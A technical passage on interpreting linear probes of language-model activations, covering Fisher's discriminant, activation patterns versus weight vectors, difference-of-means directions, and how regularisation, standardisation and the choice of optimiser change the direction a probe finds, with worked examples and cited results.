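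A weight vector w puts the average scores of the two classes w·δ apart, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. The classes are easiest to separate when the squared gap is as large as possible relative to this variance, so the best w maximises

(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which works out to Σw = cδ for some number c. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ, and ignoring the length of w, gives

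w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936. If the activations in each class also follow a normal distribution, no classifier of any kind can do better. The log-odds that a statement is true are then

log( P(true | h) / P(false | h) ) = (Σ⁻¹δ)·h + b

because the terms that are quadratic in h are the same for both classes and cancel. The right-hand side has the same form as the total that a linear probe passes through its sigmoid. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression with unlimited data of this kind does return the direction Σ⁻¹δ.

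The inverse of Σ gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. In the example, they vary most along (0.6, 0.8), where the variance is 4.1, and least along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), where it is 0.1. δ has a component of 1.2 along the first direction and 1.6 along the second. Dividing each component by the variance along its direction gives 0.29 and 16, so the weight vector points almost entirely along the second.

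Some tilt is normal in a model that uses superposition, because the directions for different concepts overlap. There would be no tilt if formality changed the activation at right angles to truth.

The size and direction of the weight vector's tilt also depend on the dataset. Suppose another researcher collects statements that are all equally formal but differ in length, and that length changes the activation along (0.6, −0.8) with the same variance of 4. The best weight vector is now (0.81, 0.59), again with 99.5% accuracy. The two researchers' probes have a cosine similarity of only 0.31, although truth changes the activation along (1, 0) in both datasets. A low cosine similarity between two accurate probes is therefore not evidence that a model represents the concept in two ways. Each probe is also only about 66% accurate on the other researcher's data, while a probe along δ is 79% accurate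 on both datasets.

### Activation patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, from an activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign of the signal in each measurement. A probe's weight vector is a filter. An electrode may have a large weight only because it picks up a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, that the classifier has to subtract from the other electrodes' readings, so a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

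To turn a filter into a pattern, one computes how strongly each coordinate varies together with the probe's score. Up to scale, this is

a = Cov(h, w·h) = Σₕw

where Σₕ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes pooled. For the best weight vector in the example, the pattern is (0.94, 0). The second coordinate, which had a weight of −0.59, has dropped out, and the pattern lies along δ.

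When w = Σ⁻¹δ, Σₕw is always a multiple of δ. This is because Σw = δ, and Σₕ, the covariance of the pooled classes, equals Σ plus a term that maps every vector to a multiple of δ.

The conversion's accuracy depends on the probe's. For the probe that reads along δ with 79% accuracy, the formula gives (2.54, 1.92), which is 37 degrees away from the direction of truth, because that probe's score still depends heavily on formality. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking the accuracy before deciding whether to interpret a pattern. They also demonstrate the conversion on recordings of electrical brain activity at rest, from which they extracted five rhythms and tried to explain each with a single source in the brain. The single sources fit the patterns nearly perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but fit the filters poorly, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.56.

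You can't tell how many coordinates a concept affects by counting a probe's nonzero weights. In the example, truth affects one coordinate but the best probe uses both. Conversely, if truth changed the activation along (0.63, 0.78) and the rest of the example stayed the same, the best weight vector would be (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate even though truth affects it more than the first. That probe would be right only 69% of the time, but no other would do better. Training a probe to have few nonzero weights therefore makes the filter sparse. If a researcher really assumes that the pattern is sparse, Haufe and colleagues suggest imposing sparsity on the pattern instead.

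### How far real probes tilt

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the tilt in their 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. Each probe predicts whether a copied activation leads to a correct answer. For each probe, they compared the weight vector, the activation pattern and the difference-of-means direction.

| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
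|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight vector and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weight vector, least similar pair of refits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Difference of means, least similar pair of refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 means that only about 9% of the weight vector's squared length lies along the pattern, compared with 66% in the two-coordinate example. The rest may cancel other variation or fit noise in the training data, and it also depends on the strength of the penalty on the weights.

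The near-perfect match between the pattern and the difference of means is partly expected. The pattern is the covariance of the activations with the probe's score, and the difference of means is proportional to the covariance of the activations with the label. Haufe and colleagues prove that the two point in the same direction for a probe fitted by least squares without a penalty. The probes here used logistic regression with a penalty, so the match did not have to be this close. Still, it mainly confirms that the probes behave as the theory predicts, and it is not separate evidence that the model itself uses the difference-of-means direction.

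Mehrafarin and Konstas refitted each probe five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the questions. Any two versions share three-quarters of their training questions, so the agreement between weight vectors from entirely separate datasets would probably be lower than 0.82. Σ⁻¹ would be expected to produce this instability. In the two-coordinate example, it multiplies any error in the estimate of δ along the quiet direction by ten, and a real model has thousands of directions, many of them quiet.

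### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark propose mass-mean probing, which separates the concept's direction, δ, from the correction for other variation. It scores new statements with Σ⁻¹δ if they come from the same distribution as the training data. It scores other statements with δ alone, because a correction for formality may reduce accuracy when the statements vary in length instead.

They tested the method on the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements, some negated, about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. On datasets the probes had not been trained on, mass-mean probes were less accurate than logistic regression for the smallest model and about equally accurate for the two larger ones. The two-coordinate example implies that δ should transfer better to new datasets, but it was not more accurate on them.

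The difference appeared when they intervened in the models. They asked a model to label translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true or false, and added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement, or subtracted it for each true one. They scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. An effect of 0 means that the model's answers did not change, and an effect of 1 means that it labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true statements true, or the reverse. These are the results for probes trained on statements about cities and their negations:

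| Model | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Across four training sets of true and false statements, the difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. Its advantage was much larger in the 13B model than in the 70B model.

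But a large effect doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means from texts unrelated to truth, which differed only in whether their last token was likely. Probes trained on these texts classified some sets of statements worse than chance, yet adding this difference of means to the 13B model still had an effect of 0.70 on false statements. True statements in the Spanish translations also tend to be probable (correlation 0.95), so the intervention may have worked by making the statement seem probable.

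One weakness of the difference of means is that it includes every property that is more common in one class. Suppose that true statements in the two-coordinate example are slightly more formal, so that s averages 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, with the same spread as before. Then δ becomes (2.6, 0.8), which is 17 degrees away from the direction of truth. The best weight vector moves by less than one degree, because it was already almost insensitive to formality. The activation pattern doesn't avoid this problem, because it follows δ.

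Data with the opposite imbalance can cancel this error. Marks and Tegmark suspect that models represent something like "close association", which links Beijing with China. It would correlate positively with truth in plain statements about cities and negatively in negated ones. Training probes on both kinds of statement improved accuracy on other datasets and increased the causal effect in the 13B model. But combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements reduced the effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the probes became more accurate. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this.

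### Reading and writing directions

The two-coordinate example suggests why δ works better in interventions. Adding δ = (2, 0) to the activation of a false statement changes y from −1 to 1 and leaves formality, s, unchanged. The best weight vector, scaled as Marks and Tegmark scaled theirs, is (1.31, −0.95). Adding it raises the probe's score as much as adding δ does and also raises y by about 2, but it lowers s by about 1.2, so the model processes a less formal statement.

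A weight vector is a rule that turns an activation into a number, while δ is a change from one activation to another. They are easy to confuse because both are lists with one number per coordinate, but they change differently when the units change. Doubling the second coordinate of every activation also doubles the second coordinate of δ, but we must halve the second weight to keep the probe's scores the same. In general, if every activation h becomes Ah for an invertible matrix A, then δ becomes Aδ, but a weight vector w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

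The cosine between a weight vector and a displacement therefore depends on the units. Doubling the second coordinate in the example raises the cosine between the best weight vector and δ from 0.81 to 0.94, and halving the coordinate lowers it to 0.57. Rescaling the space so that Σ becomes the identity matrix makes the cosine exactly 1. None of these changes affects the probe's accuracy or the effect of truth on the activation. The values of 0.30 and 0.23 for the 150 probes also depend on the units. They refer to the original activations, but the probes were trained on activations with each coordinate rescaled to unit variance, where the same comparison would generally give different values.

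*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that no rule can convert weight vectors into displacements consistently under all such changes of coordinates. The conversion requires first choosing a measure of lengths and angles. Cosines are then meaningful if the only changes allowed are rotations and uniform rescaling, but using a weight vector as a displacement also requires a fixed scale. The ordinary cosine is a reasonable convention in the residual stream. It is harder to defend inside attention heads, which compare a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others. In ordinary attention, one can multiply all the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys without changing the model's output. This can change the cosines between queries, so they are not properties of what the model computes.

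Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best reading direction is also a good writing direction in practice. They studied truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each concept, they computed a series of directions ranging from a covariance-corrected one, similar to Σ⁻¹δ, to δ. They used each direction to classify texts and also added it to the activations to steer the model. Stronger steering has more effect in any direction, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally.

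The best directions for classification reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. But the best directions for steering were closer to δ in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best classifier shifted the model's answers only 21–64% as much as δ did. For sentiment, the best classifier steered about as well as δ, and a direction between the two was 27–56% more effective than δ. This advantage over δ disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third when the texts for probing and steering matched. δ is the safer default for steering, though it isn't always the best choice.

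Steering activations towards an average direction can also fail to improve accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed one direction for a whole task by taking the mean of the activations that had led to correct answers and subtracting half the mean of the others. When they rotated the last activation of a prompt towards this direction, average accuracy stayed at 46% for LLaMA and fell from 52% to 50% for Qwen. Using a separate direction for each question raised accuracy to 85% for LLaMA and 86% for Qwen, but building those directions requires knowing the right answers.

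Reading and writing directions also need different conversions between models. Suppose a matrix M converts activations of model A into approximate activations of model B, and a matrix N converts them back. A displacement v in A becomes Mv in B. A weight vector w from A can score an activation h of B only after N has converted h, and since w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, the transferred weight vector is Nᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such matrices on neutral text for every pair of their models. Transferred weight vectors kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred differences of means had 44–93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own δ, and did worse than the weight vectors in 11 of 12 cases.

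Part of this gap comes from the AUROC scale, because a probe near the maximum can lose a lot of separation with little drop in its score. On a scale without this ceiling, the weight vectors still transferred better in 9 of the 12 cases. The matrices also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, so the conversion may have caused some of the lost steering effect, rather than any difference in how the models represent the concepts.

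## How does regularisation change what a probe finds?

The formula Σ⁻¹δ describes a probe trained on unlimited data. Real probes often have fewer training texts than the activation has coordinates, and then many different weight vectors classify every training text correctly. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tested 168 combinations of layer and dataset and found that a linear boundary could separate the training texts perfectly in 152 of them. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on the weights, called regularisation. The penalty selects one of these weight vectors, so the direction a probe finds depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

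### Three penalties

Let L(w, b) be a probe's average loss over its training texts, for example the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. The common objectives are

L2, or ridge: L(w, b) + (λ/2) Σ wⱼ²

L1, or lasso: L(w, b) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

Elastic net: L(w, b) + λ [ρ Σ |wⱼ| + ((1 − ρ)/2) Σ wⱼ²]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture in the elastic net. The penalty normally excludes the constant b. Without a penalty, logistic regression on separable texts has no best solution, because doubling a weight vector that separates them always lowers the loss. The weights the probe returns then depend on the optimiser.

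Studies define the regularisation strength in different ways, so it is easy to misread. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which trains L2 probes, leaves out the factor of ½, so the same λ gives twice the penalty. The widely used library scikit-learn instead takes a number C, which multiplies the total loss over n texts. Since C = 1/(λn), a small C means a strong penalty.

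A regularisation setting of 1/n can be mild or severe, depending on whether it is the value of λ or of C. Gao and colleagues used λ = 1/n as a baseline, which is the same as C = 1. Jiang (2026) tried C = 1/n in *Refit the Probe*, which is the same as λ = 1. With 64,000 training examples, that penalty is 64,000 times as strong as at C = 1. The probe had to classify bracket nesting depth into 11 classes, and its accuracy at one layer fell from 0.978 to 0.418. A penalty this strong pushes all the weights towards zero but doesn't apply to the constant terms, so the probe drifts towards always giving the most common answer. Its low accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the layer represents nesting depth.

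### How L2 pulls towards the difference of means

The effect of an L2 penalty is easiest to derive if the loss is half the average squared error, with labels of 1 and −1 and equally many of each. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

(Σₕ + λI) w = δ/2

where I is the identity matrix and Σₕ, as before, is the covariance of the pooled classes. The vectors Σₕw and Σw differ only by a multiple of δ, which we can move to the right-hand side. Ignoring the length of w, this leaves

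w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

The penalty has the same effect on the probe as adding noise of variance λ to every coordinate. Along a direction in which the activations have variance v, the probe divides the component of δ by v + λ instead of v. This makes little difference where v is much larger than λ. Where v is close to zero, the penalty stops the probe from multiplying the component by more than 1/λ. Once λ is much larger than every variance, the probe divides all components by nearly the same number, so w points nearly along δ.

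This happens in the two-coordinate example, where truth moves the activation along (1, 0) and formality moves it along (0.6, 0.8). The last column gives the same probe's accuracy on the other researcher's statements, which vary in length instead.

| λ | Weight vector, scaled to length 1 | Cosine with δ | Accuracy, formality varies | Accuracy, length varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.81, −0.59) | 0.81 | 99.5% | 66% |
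| 1 | (0.89, −0.46) | 0.89 | 97.6% | 69% |
| 4 | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | 89% | 72% |
| 20 | (1.00, −0.08) | 0.996 | 82% | 77% |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 1 | 79% | 79% |

As the penalty grows, the probe corrects less for formality. Its accuracy falls on statements like the training ones and rises on statements that vary in another way. A researcher who tunes λ on held-out texts from the training source will therefore choose a value near zero here, and get the direction that transfers worst.

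Logistic regression has the same limit. When the penalty is very strong, the weights are close to zero and every predicted probability is close to 0.5. The gradient of the loss there is −δ/4 for balanced classes, so the solution is approximately w = δ/(4λ). The direction of an L2-penalised probe therefore approaches the difference-of-means direction as the penalty grows without bound.

How strongly a given λ regularises the probe depends on the variances of the activations. A penalty of 4 is strong in the example, where the variances are 0.1 and 4.1, but it would be negligible in a layer with variances in the thousands. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare λ with the average variance per coordinate, which is 2.1 in the example. At λ = 2.1, the cosine with δ is 0.93.

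Probes at the two ends of this range can also differ in accuracy on a real model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trains probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict how the model resolves a conflict between instructions. The difference of means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 (at layer 14), Σ⁻¹δ with a tiny penalty of 10⁻⁶ reached 0.97 (layer 26), and logistic regression reached 0.92 (layer 20). The ranking fits the example, but each figure comes from the layer where that method did best, so the difference in layers may account for some of the gap.

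### Why L1 returns zeros

If a coordinate's weight is zero, changing it by a tiny amount ε can lower the loss by about |g|ε, where g is the slope of the loss at that point. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)ε², which is smaller than this reduction when ε is small enough, so an L2 probe gives almost every coordinate some weight. An L1 penalty adds λε, which is larger than the reduction for every ε if |g| is below λ, so the weight stays at exactly zero.

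When all the weights are zero, the slope of the loss for each coordinate is proportional to its difference of means, so as λ falls from a high value, the coordinate with the largest difference gets a nonzero weight first. With squared error, the first coordinate in the example gets a nonzero weight once λ falls below 1. The second has no difference of means, but it becomes useful for cancelling formality once the first is in use, and it gets a nonzero weight only when λ falls below 0.43. Between these values, the L1 probe uses only the first coordinate and is 79% accurate.

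When coordinates are correlated, an L1 penalty selects among them almost arbitrarily. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the best probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same scores and the same L1 penalty, so the objective favours none of them. In practice, the two neurons differ slightly, and the L1 probe gives more weight to whichever is slightly more predictive in the training sample, so a different sample can reverse the choice. With ten such neurons, the probe might select only one, even though all ten carry the concept equally well.

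An L2 penalty is half as large for (0.5, 0.5) as for (1, 0), so it would spread the weight evenly over all ten neurons. The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2005, combines L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 part removes coordinates that contribute little, and the L2 part makes near-copies share their weight. It is better for listing all the neurons that carry a concept, though the length of the list still depends on λ and ρ.

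### Rotating the activations

An L2-regularised probe doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the weight vector along with the activations changes neither the scores nor the sum of the squared weights, so the best solution in the new coordinates is the old one, rotated.

Rotation can change the sum of absolute weights, called the L1 norm. The weight vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has an L1 norm of 1.41. Only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves every vector's L1 norm the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes the same point about the sparsity penalties used to learn dictionaries.

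At λ = 0.5, the L1 probe in the example uses only the first coordinate and is 79% accurate. If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees and retrain the probe with the same penalty, it uses both coordinates, with weights in a ratio of about 6 to 1, and is 99.5% accurate. After the rotation, both coordinates have the same difference of means, so the penalty no longer excludes one of them.

### When is a sparse probe evidence of a sparse representation?

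A strong enough L1 penalty produces a sparse probe on any data, so a sparse probe is not by itself evidence that the model represents the concept sparsely, even if the probe is accurate. Suppose a concept is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, each of which shifts by one standard deviation when the concept is present and has independent noise. Any 20 of these neurons are enough to classify 98.7% of texts correctly. An L1 probe could well select about 20, those whose difference in means happened to be largest in the training sample. It would then look as if a small group of specialised neurons represented the concept, when all 1,000 do so equally.

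Accuracy often doesn't distinguish sparse probes from dense ones. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) trained probes on a version of ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and sentiment. It used an L1 penalty for probes on sparse autoencoder features and an L2 penalty for probes on raw activations, and reports that changing the type of penalty made no difference to performance. If both penalties work equally well, the zeros in the L1 probe reflect the researcher's preference for sparsity, which the data neither support nor contradict.

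Comparing the original activations with randomly rotated copies would be better evidence. Rotation doesn't change an L2 probe's accuracy, so that accuracy can serve as the baseline. If an L1 probe comes within one percentage point of it using 5 neurons on the original axes but needs hundreds of coordinates on the rotated ones, the concept lines up with the neurons. In the example with 1,000 neurons, the L1 probe would need fewer coordinates on the rotated copies, because a random rotation makes the shift larger along some axes than others.

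Two further checks distinguish a few specialised neurons from an arbitrary selection. One is to retrain the probe on different samples of text and see whether it selects the same neurons. The other is to exclude the selected neurons and retrain. If a second set does just as well, the concept can be read from a few neurons but isn't confined to them. Studies that fix the number of neurons in advance, instead of setting a penalty, need the same checks.

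### Steady accuracy, changing weights

Changing the penalty can change a probe's direction a lot while barely affecting its accuracy, because very different weight vectors can rank the texts almost equally well. Researchers sometimes conclude from stable accuracy that the direction is robust. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) does this for a probe that detects hallucinations. It describes the direction as a robust linear feature because AUROC varied by at most 0.8% across values of C from 0.001 to 10, but the direction may have changed a lot over that range.

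Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, also checked the weights. They studied true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer incorrectly. Logistic regression probes had a training accuracy between 0.980 and 1.000 at every penalty. For each probe, they compared the list of the 30 features with the largest weights to the same list for a probe trained without a penalty. They measured the overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

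| C (smaller is stronger) | Jaccard index | Shared features out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 4 |

So two probes with nearly the same training accuracy would give almost entirely different lists of the features they rely on. Training accuracy gives no reason to prefer either probe, though held-out accuracy might have. The comparison covers only the top 30 features in each list, and features ranked near 30th can swap places with little change in the probe's direction, but this is unlikely to explain an overlap of only 4.

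Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the question has no definite answer until someone chooses a penalty, and they leave logistic regression out of their main experiments, which remove features to see whether the model's answers change. They instead use a truth direction that has no penalty to set. To find it, they reverse the probe's regression, predicting the activations from each statement's truth and whether it is negated, and keep the part due to truth. When true, false, plain and negated statements are balanced, this part is proportional to the difference of means. The choice is reasonable but doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because an L2 probe's direction also approaches the difference of means as its penalty grows without limit.

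### Choosing the penalty

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the labelled texts into parts, train the probe on all but one, score it on the part left out, and keep the λ with the best average score. As with the choice of layer, they should measure the final accuracy on separate texts.

Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the penalty with nested cross-validation. They divided the questions into five folds and held one out for the final score. On the other four, they tried eight penalties from 0.0001 to 1,000, training on three folds and scoring the fourth each time, then retrained on all four with the best value. They kept all activations from one question in the same fold because these are strongly correlated, and a random split would have let a weakly penalised probe identify questions from its training data.

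RAPTOR, a method from Gao and colleagues, centres on this kind of tuning. For each combination of model, layer and concept, it trains L2 logistic probes with 100 values of λ and keeps the one that is most accurate on validation texts. It starts from the strongest penalty and moves to a weaker one only if that improves accuracy, so ties go to the probe closest to the strong-penalty limit. This is sensible when accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of λ.

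Their theory explains how a penalty can improve both accuracy and stability. It assumes that the activations are pure noise with the same variance in every direction and that the labels depend, with some randomness, on the position along one true direction. The number of texts and the number of dimensions both grow while their ratio stays fixed. The trained weight vector then has a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ at right angles to it, which comes from fitting the noise. The theory gives equations that determine α and σ from λ, the ratio of texts to dimensions, and the strength of the signal. The cosine between the weight vector and the true direction is

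α / √(α² + σ²)

and the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples is approximately

α² / (α² + σ²)

which is the square of the first. If each probe has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, the two have a cosine of only 0.81 with each other. Accuracy on new texts also rises with α/σ, so in this model the most accurate λ is also the most stable.

The theory predicts that accuracy depends on the ratio of texts to dimensions. Gao and colleagues tested this by training probes on samples of different sizes. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86. This probably overstates how well the theory fits, because each correlation is based on only six sample sizes and uses the λ that gave the highest correlation.

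In their main experiments, accuracy and stability did conflict. They measured accuracy on six datasets and six models, and stability on three of the models. To measure stability, they trained each probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the texts, and averaged the cosine similarities between the resulting directions.

| Direction | Mean accuracy at the best layer | Median stability |
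|---|---|---|
| L2 probe, C = 1 | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| L2 probe, tuned (RAPTOR) | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 0.99 |

Tuning the penalty improved both accuracy and stability over the fixed penalty, as the theory allows. Stability improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The difference of means was the most stable and the least accurate, which is impossible under the theory. The mismatch probably arises because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. δ and Σ⁻¹δ then differ even with unlimited data, and a probe has to depart from the stable direction to be accurate. The comparison is between methods, so it doesn't show how a single probe's accuracy and stability change as λ increases.

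The benefit of tuning also varied by concept. On hate speech, tuning raised the best-layer accuracy for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 68.3% to 75.9%. On statements about cities, the fixed penalty did slightly better than tuning, with 99.2% against 98.8%. When a concept is easy, validation accuracy is little help in choosing λ, and therefore in choosing the direction.

### Standardisation as a hidden penalty

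Before training a probe, many researchers standardise the activations: they subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation sⱼ. For a probe without a penalty, this changes nothing but the units. With a penalty, it changes which weights are expensive. A weight of vⱼ on the standardised coordinate is the same as a weight of

wⱼ = vⱼ / sⱼ

on the original one. An L2 penalty on the standardised weights is therefore

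(λ/2) Σ sⱼ² wⱼ²

so a weight costs less on a coordinate that barely varies.

Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and a difference of means of 2, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a difference of means of 0.1. After standardisation, both differences of means are 1, so a strongly penalised probe gives the two coordinates equal weights. Dividing these weights by the standard deviations converts them back to the original coordinates, where their ratio is 1 to 20. The difference of means, (2, 0.1), points almost entirely along the first coordinate, and its cosine with the probe's direction is only 0.10. In general, under a strong L2 penalty, the direction of a probe trained on standardised data approaches the vector with components δⱼ/sⱼ² instead of δ.

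If the coordinates are independent, these weights are right for classification, but they can differ greatly from the activation pattern. Jiang found an extreme case in a pretrained Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent update instead of attention. The probe was for whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. After conversion to the original units, its direction carried no more of the activations' variance than a random direction, on average. In most of the other models and tasks, the probe's direction carried tens of times as much variance as a random one.

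Whether the activations are standardised also changes the penalty's effect. Without standardisation, a coordinate with very large variance needs only a tiny weight to affect the score, so the penalty barely restrains it. Residual streams often have a few such coordinates, and both Gao and colleagues and Mehrafarin and Konstas standardise so that these do not dominate. But standardising makes the L2 penalty depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the activations changes each coordinate's standard deviation.

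### What a study should report

Researchers who interpret a probe's direction should report the full objective, including whether the loss is a sum or an average, along with λ or C and the number of training texts. They should also state whether they standardised the activations and whether the published direction is in standardised or original units. If they tuned the penalty, they should report the range of values they tried, the score they used to choose among them, and whether related texts could fall on both sides of a split.

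Studies should report the accuracy at each penalty alongside the cosine between the weight vectors at different penalties, since the direction can change even when the accuracy does not. The cosine between the probe's weight vector and the difference of means shows how much the two directions differ, and training on several samples shows how much of the probe's direction is repeatable. A study that claims sparsity from an L1 or elastic-net probe should also report the number of nonzero weights at each λ, the overlap between the neurons selected in different samples, and the results for an L2 probe and for rotated activations.

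## How does the optimiser change what a probe finds?

An L2 penalty selects one weight vector from the many that fit the training texts. Without a penalty, or when training stops early, the result also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step.

The optimiser makes no difference if the probe has an L2 penalty and trains until its weights stop changing, because the penalised loss has only one minimum. Gradient descent can take a long time to reach that minimum because it makes the slowest progress along directions in which the activations vary little. The probe's correction for variation unrelated to the concept depends on those same directions.

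The choice of optimiser matters most when the probe is unpenalised and the training texts are linearly separable, which they almost always are when the activation has more coordinates than there are training texts.

### Three kinds of margin

On separable texts, the weights of an unpenalised probe keep growing, but their direction can settle. An optimiser's tendency to settle on one particular direction is its implicit bias, and researchers describe it in terms of margins. With labels y of 1 and −1, the margin of a probe is

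(lowest value of y(w·h) among the training texts) / (size of w)

The size of w can be measured by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), its L1 norm (the sum of absolute weights) or its L∞ norm (the largest absolute weight). Each norm gives a different margin, so the direction with the largest margin can depend on the norm.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest L2 margin. This happens because each text's influence on the weight update is roughly proportional to exp(−y(w·h)), where y(w·h) is the text's score. A text with a score of 12 has about 14% as much influence as one with a score of 10. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 24 and 20, and the figure falls to 2%. Eventually only the texts nearest the boundary affect the direction,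 so a single mislabelled text can change it a great deal. The difference of means, by contrast, gives every text in a class the same influence.

The probe's direction approaches this limit very slowly. Its distance from the limit after t steps is proportional to 1/log t, whereas the loss is proportional to 1/t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

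Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extended the result to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method chooses the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, as measured by a given norm, and tends to the largest margin under that norm. The L2 norm gives gradient descent. The L1 norm gives a form of coordinate descent that changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step. It tends to the largest L1 margin, which favours sparse weights. The result holds for unpenalised training with small steps. If the loss has an L2 penalty, coordinate descent reaches the same dense weights as any other method that minimises it.

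Many probes are trained with Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. At each step, Adam moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so every weight moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam tends to the largest L∞ margin if it uses all the training texts at every step and its learning rate shrinks slowly enough towards zero.

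The names of these margins vary. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) write that Adam favours the L1 margin, but they mean the same thing as Zhang and colleagues. Tsilivis and colleagues name the margin after the norm used to measure distances between activations, and limiting the largest weight corresponds to measuring those distances with the L1 norm.

### The same data, three directions

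Suppose the activation for a text is x = y(2, 1), so every true statement gives (2, 1) and every false one gives (−2, −1). The following three weight vectors all classify every text correctly.

| Weight vector | L2 margin | L∞ margin | L1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | **2.24** | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | **3** | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | **2** |

Starting from zero, gradient descent returns a probe in the direction (2, 1), Adam (1, 1) and coordinate descent (1, 0). Each optimiser follows its direction from the first step, because the gradient in this simple case always points along (2, 1). Gradient descent's weights are proportional to the concept's effect, Adam's are evenly spread and coordinate descent's are sparse.

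The contrast is greater in a layer with 5,120 neurons. If a concept changes all of them by different amounts and nothing else varies, Adam gives every neuron a weight of the same size, while coordinate descent uses only the neuron that changes most. Someone who counts nonzero weights would call the concept fully distributed under Adam and perfectly neuron-sparse under coordinate descent. Real activations vary for many other reasons, so coordinate descent would normally need more than one neuron, but the count would still depend on the optimiser.

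The directions that Adam and coordinate descent find also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees turns (2, 1) into (0.71, 2.12). Adam again returns (1, 1), which is now the direction (1, 0) in the original coordinates. Coordinate descent now selects the second coordinate, which is the direction (0.71, 0.71) in the original coordinates. The rotation has swapped the directions these two methods find, while gradient descent still finds the same one.

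### Conditions on the result for Adam

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues omits ε, a small stability constant that Adam normally adds to the denominator. On separable texts the gradients shrink towards zero, but ε eventually stops the denominator from shrinking with them. Adam then behaves like gradient descent and converges to the solution with the largest L2 margin. Few probes train long enough to get there, so Zhang and colleagues consider the version without ε more realistic.

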